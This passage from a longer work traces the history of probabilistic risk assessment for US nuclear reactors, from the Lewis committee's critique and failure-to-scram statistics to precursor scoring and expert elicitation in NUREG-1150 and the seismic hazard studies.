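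Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous. The team gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as the crew at Browns Ferry had done, and often used the pessimistic assumptions used in licensing. It also "smoothed" the release categories by adding 10 percent of the probability of neighboring categories to each one. For an unlikely category next to a common one, this addition could exceed the original estimate. The committee called the smoothing "plain wrong" even though it increased the estimated risk. Nobody could assume that the errors in the two directions canceled out, because their sizes were unknown.

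Many of these problems might have been found earlier if outsiders had been able to follow the calculations. The committee found the report "inscrutable" and its peer review inadequate. This weakened one of the method's main advantages over expert judgment, that other people can check each step. The team had sometimes ignored or evaded good points raised by critics, though the committee also complained that useful comments were lost among poor ones. It said part of the NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality".

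### What the NRC withdrew

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the findings. In a statement of January 18, 1979, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident. But it did not reject the whole study, and supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

The Commission told its staff that they could use the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, as long as they took the Lewis committee's criticisms into account. They could not make those probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate a system's absolute failure rate only if they had adequate data. Anyone who requested a copy of the study would also receive the Lewis report. The staff also had to review how far past licensing decisions had relied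 on the study, and the commissioners would then decide whether that reliance was justified.

This division was reasonable, but it left the NRC without a usable answer to the question that had prompted the study. The agency could say which accidents deserved more attention at a plant like Surry, but it had no reliable figure for how safe Surry was. Ten weeks later, a small loss of coolant led to the core melt at Three Mile Island. Investigators noted that Rasmussen's team had, four years earlier, identified such accidents as major contributors to risk, and they urged the NRC to make more use of the method.

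A 1984 NRC review of the field gave wider error ranges. It put the uncertainty in core melt frequency at about a factor of ten for accidents that began with equipment inside the plant, before allowing for doubts about the models. For fires, floods and earthquakes, it gave a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction. The review also acknowledged that nobody could check the results directly, because the industry had too little operating experience to test a typical estimate of one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

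### A search at every plant

In 1985 the NRC concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk, but it still wanted a systematic search for weaknesses at each one. Earlier assessments had found problems specific to individual plants, some of which owners could fix cheaply with a new procedure or a minor design change. In November 1988 the NRC asked every owner to carry out an individual plant examination. Owners were to learn how severe accidents would unfold at their plants, identify the most likely sequences, estimate the chances of core damage and a radioactive release, and reduce them where necessary. The NRC accepted a Level 1 PRA as a way to examine the chance of core damage and strongly encouraged owners to use one. The first request left out fires, earthquakes and other external events, which the NRC added later.

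The NRC received 75 submissions covering 108 reactors. The estimated core damage frequencies ranged from less than one in a million per reactor-year to more than one in 10,000. Some of this spread came from real differences between plants, especially in the electrical, cooling-water and ventilation systems that support the main safety equipment. Some came from analysts' different assumptions about which backup equipment would work and how often operators would make mistakes, so a low estimate could reflect optimistic assumptions rather than a safer plant.

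The examinations were more convincing as a search for weak points. At many plants, station blackout, in which the plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators, was a leading contributor to risk. Others were vulnerable because a single cooling-water system served several supposedly separate pumps. Owners made or planned hundreds of improvements, many of them changes to procedures and training. However, the NRC had not defined "vulnerability", so two owners could describe the same weakness differently.

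In 1991 the ACRS warned that NRC staff were using PRA inconsistently, with different treatments of uncertainty and different amounts of deliberate pessimism. The NRC (1994) responded with a review of how its staff used the method. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA more widely alongside its deterministic rules.

Critics worried that regulators would use uncertain estimates to justify weaker protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accused the NRC of approving cuts in safety margins on the basis of "incomplete and inaccurate" assessments, and called on it to stop until it had corrected them. An error in a PRA does matter more when the PRA is used to justify reducing protection, because an owner who removes a pump on the basis of a mistaken estimate may deprive the public of protection it needed, whereas adding an unnecessary pump wastes money.

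### Rankings and missing sequences

A PRA is usually more reliable for ranking risks than for estimating their total. If an analyst overstates the failure rate of every valve by the same factor, the valves may still be ranked correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if the analyst leaves out common causes. Suppose the owner of the two-pump plant considers adding a third identical pump. This would make losing all the pumps 100 times less likely if they fail independently, but only about 7 percent less likely if the shared cause disables all three. A third pump of a different design, which fails one time in 100 but does not share the cause, would make the loss 99 percent less likely. The analysis can support choosing the different design even though nobody knows the exact probability of the shared cause, because that design is better over a wide range of values.

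No calculation of this kind can show that its list of accident sequences is complete. Rasmussen's team conceded this but argued that they had missed nothing important. They had identified all the major sources of radioactive material at a plant. A large release required the fuel to melt, and engineers understood the physical conditions that would melt it. This reasoning was a good way to narrow down the kinds of accident that could happen. But engineers could know that fuel melts without cooling and still overlook a way for the cooling to fail, as the study's treatment of fire suggests.

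Lewis and colleagues thought the practical aim should be to show that any missing sequences added little to the total, but they disagreed about whether anyone could show this. Some thought unknown sequences would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, because nobody had found an important new one in the three years since publication. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that analysts could ever be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by actual experience.

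Von Hippel's doubt was well founded for a figure as low as one in 20,000. If the team had overlooked a sequence that would melt a core once in 5,000 reactor-years, the true total would be five times their estimate. Large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978, so there was only a 6 percent chance that the missing accident would already have happened. Three years without a meltdown after publication were therefore weak evidence that the study's list of accident sequences was complete. The committee noted that the records of ordinary plants offered a more sensitive test, because parts of a missing sequence should begin to appear there before the full sequence ever melted a core.

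## Operating records: what years without an accident can show

By 1975 commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years, and none of the large ones had melted its core. This record was the easiest argument for reactor safety to explain, and the AEC had used a similar one before. Walker and Wellock write that in the 1950s the safety record of the agency's own experimental reactors had encouraged it to think that the chance of an accident could be kept to "an acceptable calculated risk". A longer record without an accident is stronger evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how strong.

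### The rule of three

Suppose every reactor has the same chance, p, of an accident in any year. The chance that n reactor-years pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would be a surprise, so the run counts as evidence against it. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a run this clean would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3. This gives the rule of three: if nothing happens in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance per trial is about 3/n. Engineers use the same arithmetic to check emergency cooling with 59 computer runs, because 3/59 is about 5 percent.

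After 200 reactor-years without a core melt, the upper bound is 3/200, or one core melt in 67 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average more than one a year. Supporting a claim of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without one, which 100 reactors would need 300 years to accumulate. Minutes of an ACRS (1983) subcommittee put American experience from 1969 to 1979 at 432 reactor-years. Even if there had been no core melt in that time, the bound would have been only one in 144 reactor-years.

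The true risk in 1975 may well have been below the upper bound, at one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. But 200 reactor-years without a melt could hardly distinguish that risk from one ten times higher. The chance of such a record was 98 percent if the true risk was one in 10,000, and still 82 percent if it was one in 1,000. The record was good evidence only against much higher risks, such as one melt in 50 reactor-years, at which the chance of seeing no melts would have been about 2 percent.

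Many of those 200 reactor-years also came from small plants, which were poor evidence about the large ones then starting up.

### Failure to shut down

A reactor's shutdown system provides far more data than the core does, because plants test the system about once a month and need it several times a year. Even so, regulators and the industry argued about its reliability for 15 years.

An anticipated transient without scram starts with an ordinary disturbance, such as the closing of a valve that cuts the reactor off from its normal cooling. The control rods should then enter the core within seconds, an action called a scram. If they stay out, the reactor keeps producing power, and the pressure may rise enough to damage pipes or the valves that the backup cooling needs. The core could be uncovered within minutes.

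E. P. Epler, the ACRS consultant, had raised the problem in 1969. In September 1973 the AEC staff responded with a report, WASH-1270, that set numerical targets. According to Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, the staff wanted the country to have no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years and assumed that it would eventually have 1,000 reactors, which gave a limit of one in a million per reactor-year. According to the NRC, a serious accident meant one that exceeded the dose limits in the siting rule. The staff allotted a tenth of the limit, or one in 10 million per reactor-year, to accidents caused by a failure to shut down.

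Operating experience could not have shown that a reactor's shutdown system fails no more than once in a million attempts. Under the rule of three, that claim requires 3 million attempts without a failure. With monthly tests, this would take 250,000 reactor-years, according to the NRC staff's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978). Commercial reactors similar to the American ones had run for nearly 700 reactor-years.

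The staff compared three estimates of the chance that a shutdown system would fail when needed. One came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities.

| Estimate | Experience counted | Failures counted | Middle estimate, per million attempts | 95 percent upper bound, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 110,000 attempts, about 75,000 of them naval | 0 | 3 | 13 |
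| AEC staff, 1973 | 1,600 reactor-years, about 1,000 of them naval | 2 | 69 | 160 |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Nearly 700 reactor-years, all commercial | 1 | 110 | 300 |

The highest middle estimate is 37 times the lowest, mainly because the analysts disagreed about which reactors and which failures to count. (By the rule of three, EPRI's upper bound should have been 27 per million. The NRC staff noted that the institute had made an error of a factor of two.)

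EPRI left out the West German failure, which occurred in the shutdown relays at the Kahl plant. The plant had installed new relays, which worked when tested before the restart. Within about two weeks, heat from their coils had hardened a badly cured coating and stuck the contacts together. This type of relay had a long and successful record, and the trouble apparently began when its manufacturer moved production to another factory. EPRI argued that the failure no longer counted because the manufacturer had corrected the process, a principle it called "rectifiability".

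The NRC staff replied with the example of a shutdown system that has ten hidden defects, each of which would disable it once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them can be expected to show up in the first 1,000 reactor-years. After engineers fix it, nine-tenths of the risk remains. Repairs help a great deal in an unreliable system, because the worst defects appear early, but in a very reliable system nobody knows how many defects are left or how much a repair has achieved. The staff called it a paradox that highly reliable systems were "more troublesome to the statistical analyst" than poor ones.

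EPRI inferred the Navy's operating record from conversations with people who knew Navy practices. The NRC staff examined the actual record and thought EPRI had misread it, but the record was classified, so outsiders could not check either version. The staff left out the naval data and said that including it would not have changed their conclusion.

Manufacturers also argued that a reactor's control rods were unlikely to all jam at once, because each of the many rods has its own drive and the drives differ slightly. No rod failure on record had come close to preventing a shutdown. The staff agreed that this was reassuring but could not quantify it, because the same record was also consistent with a failure rate between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

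The industry concluded from the operating record that the danger was negligible, while the staff concluded that nobody had demonstrated the reliability the targets required. The staff had the better argument, since the applicant has to prove that a plant is safe. The staff settled on a rate of 30 failures per million shutdown attempts, which allowed for some improvement in future systems. With about six upsets a year serious enough to matter, a reactor would fail to shut down about twice in 10,000 years. That was about 200 times the staff's target, even though they had just relaxed it to one in a million per year, partly because they now expected the country to have closer to 500 reactors than 1,000. Hanauer (1979) subtitled his paper *Anticipated Transients Without Scram* "Will It Ever End?" and wrote that a resolution "continues to elude our grasp".

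### Browns Ferry 3 and Salem

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama tried to shut the reactor down for routine maintenance, and 76 of its 185 control rods did not go all the way in. Water had collected in the piping that receives the discharge from the rod drives, leaving no room for the discharge from the drives on one side of the core. The operators needed several more attempts over about 15 minutes to insert all the rods. The failure was hydraulic, although manufacturers had maintained two years earlier that any common-cause failure would be electrical.

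On February 25, 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days before. Nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to order a shutdown at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

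The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* explains that the Salem event did no damage because the reactor was at low power and the operators were already at the right control panel. If the reactor had been at full power and nobody had acted, pressure in a plant of this type could have passed the staff's limit in about 100 seconds.

The Salem failures also exposed a weakness in all three earlier estimates. If each attempt had an independent 30-in-a-million chance of failing, two failures in a row would happen about once in a billion pairs of attempts. But the Salem failures were not independent. The plant had neglected its breakers, and the failures would probably have continued until someone repaired them. The average failure rate across many plants can be low even when one plant's shutdown system does not work.

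In June 1984 the NRC adopted a rule on reactors that fail to shut down. Boiling-water reactors needed a separate way to trigger the control rods and to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, and enough capacity to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. Pressurized-water reactors needed independent equipment to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply, and those from two of the three manufacturers also needed a second shutdown system. A major reason for the rule was that nobody could prove the existing shutdown systems were reliable enough, so the NRC required protection that would still work if they failed.

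The numbers behind the rule were less consistent. After Salem, the staff put the chance of failure in Westinghouse plants at 200 per million attempts, but their analysis used 30 per million because owners were modifying the breakers and maintaining them better. The staff had refused EPRI this kind of credit for repairs in 1978. The credit is justified only if the breakers accounted for about 85 percent of the risk. The target had also changed again, to one in 100,000 per reactor-year. This was 100 times looser than in 1973, though the staff had not defined the accident in quite the same way each time.

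By the time of the NRC's 2003 review, no American shutdown system had failed completely since the rule. Automatic shutdowns had dropped from about four a year per reactor in 1983 to one every two years, which reduced the danger but also left engineers fewer real shutdowns to learn from. Estimates of the failure rate still ranged from about 2 to 57 per million attempts, and the NRC expected to need many more years of experience to narrow that range. It had also found that fuel kept in the core longer could distort and slow the control rods, a problem nobody had considered when writing the rule.

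### The fire and the stuck valve

Counting only accidents discards most of the information in an operating record, because a day when a plant comes close to core damage counts the same as a day when nothing happens.

On March 22, 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a temporary foam seal around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours, according to the NRC, and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, reproduce a log of what happened at that reactor:

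- 12:51 p.m.: Operators shut the reactor down.
- 12:54: They lost the electrical boards that powered its cooling systems.
- About 1:00: The main steam valves closed, which stopped the last of the main high-pressure pumps.
- 1:20: Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure, so that ordinary low-pressure pumps could supply water.
- 6:00: The relief valves closed again because their air supply had failed. Only the small pumps that serve the control rods could still add water.
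- 9:50: Operators regained control of the valves.

While operators were lowering the pressure, the water dropped from its usual level of about 5 meters above the fuel to as little as 1.2 meters, but the fuel stayed covered. Normal cooling resumed early the next morning.

The fire led to new regulations, but a less noticed event two years later did not. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, like Three Mile Island. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, took it to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and shut off the emergency pumps while coolant was still escaping. After about 20 minutes, they realized that the valve was open, and they blocked the line. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and its fuel was unharmed. Early in 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues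 that the same mistake at full power could damage a core. The company had not passed the warning on to its other customers by March 1979, when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

### Scoring a near miss

The Lewis committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyze such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began the work in 1979, as the Accident Sequence Precursor program. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) describes how the program screened about 19,400 reports that plants had filed on events between 1969 and 1979. Analysts chose 529 for close study and classed 169 as precursors, events that completed part of a sequence leading to core damage.

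The analysts scored each precursor by estimating the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had actually gone wrong. If the event was the start of an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they put it on an event tree and multiplied the probabilities that the remaining safety systems would fail. If a plant had found a safety system broken when nothing else was wrong, they first estimated the probability that an accident would have begun while the system was out of action.

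In February 1973, for example, a test at Maine Yankee after an ice storm found that the valve feeding one emergency pump had frozen shut and that the valve for a second would open only partway. The plant would have needed these pumps after a small pipe break. The study recorded the valves as out of action for 360 hours, half the time between monthly tests. If small breaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, as Rasmussen's team estimated, the chance of one in those 360 hours is about one in 24,000. To score the event, the analyst multiplies this by the chance that the plant's other defenses would have failed too. But the storm had struck earlier on the day of the test, and if the valves were frozen for only 12 hours, the score should be 30 times lower.

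Operating records include failures even if nobody has imagined them, and few analysts drawing a fault tree would have thought of ice on two valve stems. The reports contained other common causes of this kind. At Point Beach in 1974 and Kewaunee in 1975, clogged strainers disabled the backup pumps that supply water to the steam generators. At Turkey Point in 1974, three such pumps failed to start in one test, partly because someone had overtightened their seals.

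Minarick and Kukielka found 52 precursors with scores of at least one in 1,000. From the scores, they estimated that reactors had suffered severe core damage at a rate of between once in 590 and once in 220 reactor-years, far above Rasmussen's estimate of once in 20,000. Three events account for about 85 percent of the higher estimate, and without them it would be about once in 1,500. Three Mile Island scored 1 because its core was damaged. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.4, and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which a dropped light bulb led to the loss of many instruments, scored 0.25.

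An estimate that depends so heavily on one accident is very uncertain. William Cottrell, who directed the center that did the study, asked in the study's preface whether, as of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every 4 years or every 100. He thought the estimate might be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

### A factor of thirty

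The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, reviewed the study in 1982 and concluded that its estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) lists INPO's reasons. INPO factored in the improvements that plants had made since the accidents. It argued that some of the failures were irrelevant and that the event trees left out useful equipment. It also counted reactor-years up to 1982 but added no precursors from after 1979, which was bound to lower the rate.

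Basin and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two groups used for the Browns Ferry fire. The largest differences were over what operators could repair or improvise.

| What could fail | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core would be damaged if the high-pressure supply failed and the operators then either could not lower the pressure or had no low-pressure water. On these figures alone, the chance of damage is about one in three for Oak Ridge and one in 300 for INPO. Oak Ridge was probably too pessimistic in assuming there would be no high-pressure water, since the crew could have connected several other pumps. But INPO's 0.05 was also a judgment about how people would perform during a fire. The crew did keep the core covered that day, but one success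 is not enough to show whether a crew would succeed two times in three or almost every time.

Basin and colleagues blamed much of the gap on systematic bias in the two groups. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not entirely disinterested. They nevertheless criticized the study, recommending its scores for ranking events but warning against treating the total as a reliable estimate of risk.

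Minogue, the NRC's research director, reported that the study's analysts had lowered their range slightly, to between one in 770 and one in 290. Published risk assessments averaged about one in 3,000. He considered the two "not inconsistent" if one left out Three Mile Island, the fire and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that plants had fixed what caused them. This was the rectifiability argument again, now made by an NRC official. The fixes were real, but leaving out those three events removed the best evidence of what the risk assessments might be missing.

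A preliminary analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave about one in 4,000, which Minogue cautiously read as a sign of improvement. The program became a regular check on the industry. The NRC (1999) reported that the program had covered every year through 1997, and that the agency's goal was no more than one "significant precursor" a year. This goal limited the number of such events but not their severity, so a year with one fire like the one at Browns Ferry would have met it.

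The scores depend on what plants report. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the 19,400 reports, they found four precursors they had missed, and estimated that they had caught 83 percent of the total. They could not catch what plants had left out or failed to notice, such as the corrosion of a reactor vessel's lid that Davis-Besse discovered only in 2002. Davis-Besse's 1977 event was the closest precedent for the Three Mile Island accident, but the study gave it a low score even after that accident. When a member of the NRC staff objected, Minarick told the ACRS subcommittee that the plant's report had not given enough information about the emergency pumps.

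These estimates also depend on the model. The model gave the 1980 shutdown failure at Browns Ferry, which helped persuade the NRC to write a new rule, a score of only about three in 10,000, mainly because the system had worked a short time before. Minogue warned that estimates become less reliable farther along an event tree, because each step relies more on analysis and less on observation. Plants had lost outside power often enough to provide a useful count, but they had lost their backup water supply only a few times, and the study based its failure rate for that system on eight events. For the last steps before core damage, where a crew has to improvise, the analysts had almost no events to count and used their own judgment.

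## Expert estimates where data and experiments run out

Analysts had even fewer events to count when estimating what happens after a core is damaged. By the late 1980s, nobody had seen molten fuel break out of the vessel of an American-type reactor. Small-scale experiments had imitated parts of the process, and computer codes gave different results for the rest. Analysts usually supplied the missing probabilities themselves, often with little explanation.

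Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for making these judgments openly. The organizers choose several experts, break the question into parts, train the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities, record their reasons and combine their answers. The main nuclear example is the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, which studied five plants.

The NRC published a first draft in February 1987. Critics objected, among other things, to how the analysts had chosen their experts and documented their judgments, and the agency substantially changed both the analysis and the report. James Taylor wrote in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* that a committee led by Herbert Kouts then examined whether the second draft, from June 1989, had dealt adequately with the comments on the first. That committee and one from the American Nuclear Society were generally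 positive, and both recommended publishing the report without a major reanalysis.

### How the panels worked

The project's analysts listed the uncertain quantities that mattered most to the risk and for which no widely accepted data existed. Seven panels of 3 to 10 experts considered 28 questions about these quantities and could add or drop some. The experts came from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors. They judged, for example, how badly the seals on a reactor's main pumps would leak without cooling, how much hydrogen a melting core would produce, and how far the pressure in the containment would jump when the reactor vessel broke.

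Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts first. People estimating uncertain quantities tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. If an expert gives many ranges and is 90 percent sure of each, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The experts practiced on questions from an almanac so they could see how often their ranges missed.

Each panel then heard from researchers and plant representatives, often for several days. The analysts suggested ways to split each question into easier ones. To judge whether a broken vessel would lead to a broken containment, for example, an expert could estimate how much molten fuel would escape, how much heat it would give to the air and how much pressure the building could bear.

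The experts had one to four months to study the evidence and make their own calculations. At a final meeting they explained their methods but did not share their probabilities, because people in a group may shift their answers to conform. Interviewers then questioned the experts, nearly always one at a time, and wrote down their estimates and reasoning so the experts could check them.

Finally, the analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions, giving each expert equal weight. The NRC cited studies in which this simple method had performed best. Equal weighting also avoids arguments over which expert is best, but it means an expert who has spent years on a problem counts no more than one who has just studied it for the panel.

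### Five plants

The analysts combined the uncertainties by repeated random sampling, as applicants do in realistic emergency cooling calculations. The table shows the results for three of the plants. It covers accidents that begin with equipment failures, operating errors or a loss of outside power, and leaves out fires and earthquakes.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
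|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 |

*Core damage accidents per million reactor-years.*

The fourth plant, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, had a median of about one per million and a 95th percentile above ten per million. At the fifth, Zion in Illinois, the main danger was the loss of a cooling-water system whose duplicate pumps all fed one shared pipe. According to the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of the same study, that loss would make the main pumps' seals leak and disable the emergency pumps meant to replace the escaping water.

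The upper ends of the ranges in the table are 15 to 37 times the lower ends. Rasmussen's team had given a 25-fold range in 1975, which the Lewis committee considered much too narrow. The analysts of 1990 had better methods and more data, and they were describing individual plants instead of a whole fleet, so a similar range was easier to defend. But their ranges covered only the accidents they had modeled. The Kouts committee advised caution about any core damage frequency below ten per million reactor-years, because events outside the analysis might matter more. The medians for Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf are well below that threshold.

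Analysts in 1975 had poorly recognized the danger of leaking pump seals. Including these leaks raised the estimated frequency of small losses of coolant at Surry tenfold. Even so, Surry's estimated core damage frequency fell from 46 per million in the Reactor Safety Study to a median of 23, partly because the plant could now share emergency equipment between its two reactors. Von Hippel was right to suspect that the earlier study was incomplete, but its total for Surry does not appear to have been too low.

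Expert disagreement accounts for only part of the ranges in the table. Plant records supplied many of the most important inputs, and only two of the seven expert panels dealt with the frequency of core damage, while the other five dealt with what would happen afterwards. Where the analysts used a panel, they averaged the experts' estimates. This merged each expert's own uncertainty with the differences among experts, so the final range does not show how much each contributed. Two rival studies of earthquakes show more clearly how much the choice of experts can matter.

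### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so instruments have recorded few of them. Analysts still need a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. To draw one, they must judge where earthquakes can start, how often they happen and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, funded by the NRC, and EPRI, the utilities' research institute, each used expert panels to produce seismic hazard curves for plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC's staff considered both sets equally valid. The analysts used both in the same models of Surry and Peach Bottom, so any difference in the results came from the curves.

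| Plant and hazard study | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, Livermore | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Surry, EPRI | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |
| Peach Bottom, Livermore | 0.05 | 4.4 | 77 | 270 |
| Peach Bottom, EPRI | 0.02 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13 |

*Core damage accidents caused by earthquakes, per million reactor-years.*

At Peach Bottom, Livermore's mean for earthquakes was 25 times EPRI's. The mean for fires there was 20 per million, so an owner relying on Livermore's experts would have considered earthquakes the plant's greatest danger, while one relying on EPRI's would have worried much more about fire. The NRC attributed the gap mainly to differences in methods and assumptions. Livermore allowed for great uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance but divided the country into fairly coarse earthquake zones. EPRI used much finer zones and allowed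 for very little uncertainty about how shaking weakens.

The medians are closer together than the means, because a few high estimates can pull up a mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The mean is about one in 4,800, which is 21 times the other four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 percent of it. A low outlier has little effect. If the fifth expert had said one in 10 million, the mean would be one in 125,000.

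Something similar happened in the Livermore study, where one of five experts on ground motion chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. His answers dominated the mean at many sites. If he had one chance in five of being right, the mean correctly reflected the danger, and leaving him out would have hidden it. But he got a fifth of the weight because the panel had five members, not because anyone had judged his model to be that credible. Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, and its estimates dropped much closer to EPRI's.

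### The 1997 guidance

Disagreements among experts had also led to disagreements about how much shaking a plant should be designed to withstand. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI therefore sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee asked experts to evaluate all the credible models instead of defending their own. The experts question the models' supporters and one another in workshops. The study's leaders are responsible for making the final distribution represent the range of informed scientific opinion, and they may abandon equal weights if they would distort that range.

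The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's siting rule requires an analysis of the uncertainty in earthquake estimates. In response, the agency published guidance that describes four levels of study, which increase in cost and complexity. At the simplest level, a small team reviews the literature, and at the most elaborate, a full panel of experts makes its own evaluations.

The SSHAC procedure protects less against conformity than the private estimates in NUREG-1150 did, but it gives experts a chance to discover that they have misunderstood a question or overlooked some data. A review panel of the National Academies thought SSHAC's most important message was that careful selection of experts and skillful management of their discussions improve the result. SSHAC expected its procedure to make two groups studying the same site less likely to reach very different answers. Such agreement would not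 establish that the answers were accurate, since both groups could be wrong in the same way.

### How often a large pipe breaks

The NRC later used expert elicitation to reconsider the complete break of the largest pipe, the accident at the center of its emergency cooling rule. No such pipe had broken at a commercial plant, but experts could extrapolate from records of cracks and small leaks. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) reported a panel's estimates of how often breaks of different sizes would occur in each of the two main types of reactor.

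The agency wanted these figures for a rule it had proposed in 2005. The proposal set a "transition" break size for each type of reactor and would keep the existing requirements for breaks up to that size. A plant would still have to survive larger breaks, but its owner could analyze them with more realistic assumptions and would not have to assume a further equipment failure or a loss of outside power.

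For their main results, Tregoning and colleagues combined the experts' answers with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high outliers. In the earthquake example, multiplying the five estimates together and taking the fifth root gives one in 40,000 instead of one in 4,800. Rasmussen's team had combined its two control-rod figures in the same way, which dismayed the Lewis committee. The method is more defensible for a panel, because it shows what a typical member believes. But the ordinary mean is usually better for a regulator deciding whether to relax a rule, who needs to know how many accidents to expect.

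Tregoning and colleagues acknowledged that other ways of combining the experts' answers could give significantly different results, and did not recommend one set of estimates for every use. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC staff withdrew the final version of the rule they had sent to the commissioners.

### Three fears about the containment

Later research tested some of the beliefs behind the 1990 estimates. One fear was direct containment heating, in which molten fuel sprays out of a vessel still at high pressure, breaks into fine droplets, and heats the air fast enough to burst the containment. The NRC sponsored experiments and an analysis of 34 Westinghouse plants with large dry containments or similar ones kept below atmospheric pressure. The analysis, published in 1996, found that direct heating was very unlikely to break these containments.

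That reassurance did not extend to plants with ice-condenser containments, such as Sequoyah. These buildings are weaker and rely on ice to condense the steam. Lowering the reactor's pressure before the vessel broke could prevent direct heating, but the containment might still fail if hydrogen accumulated. The plants have igniters to burn off hydrogen in small amounts, but the igniters would lose power in a blackout and could set off a large explosion when power returned.

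A second fear was that molten fuel could melt through the steel liner of the Mark I containment, a compact design used at Peach Bottom and many other boiling-water reactors. The containment floor is level with the area beneath the reactor vessel, so the fuel could flow across it to the liner. The NUREG-1150 panel split between experts who thought melt-through nearly certain and others who thought it very unlikely. Averaging such answers can produce a probability near 50 percent, even though no one on the panel believes that figure.

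Experiments and analysis later convinced the NRC that melt-through soon after the vessel failed was "physically unreasonable" if water covered the floor. But a long loss of electrical power would stop most of the pumps that could deliver the water. Such a loss was also the largest contributor to Peach Bottom's estimated core damage frequency from internal causes. A separate NRC review of Mark I plants had identified an alternative water supply as a worthwhile improvement.

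The third fear was that molten fuel would fall into water at the bottom of the vessel and cause a steam explosion violent enough to hurl part of the vessel through the containment. In 1996 an NRC-sponsored review group concluded that this was very unlikely and added little or nothing to the overall risk. The group was itself a panel of experts, so its conclusion was weaker confirmation than a full-scale test would have been, but it had more research to draw on than earlier panels.

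### Agreement and accuracy

Elicitation was most useful where it exposed disagreement. A single best estimate for earthquakes at Peach Bottom would have hidden a 25-fold difference between two respectable studies. The experts' disagreement over the Mark I liner revealed a question that experiments could help settle, and their written reasons showed researchers which assumptions to test.

Agreement among experts is harder to interpret because panel members often relied on the same experiments and computer codes. Five matching answers could therefore be much weaker evidence than five independent ones. Before the LOFT tests, for example, everyone who trusted the existing codes would have made the same mistake about the blowdown.

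Nobody can check the panels' probabilities against outcomes the way they can check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. Checking an expert's estimate that a containment has a 10 percent chance of failing in a core melt would take dozens of core melts. The almanac questions could reveal overconfidence, but an expert who learns to give sensible ranges for the lengths of rivers may still be overconfident about how molten fuel behaves.

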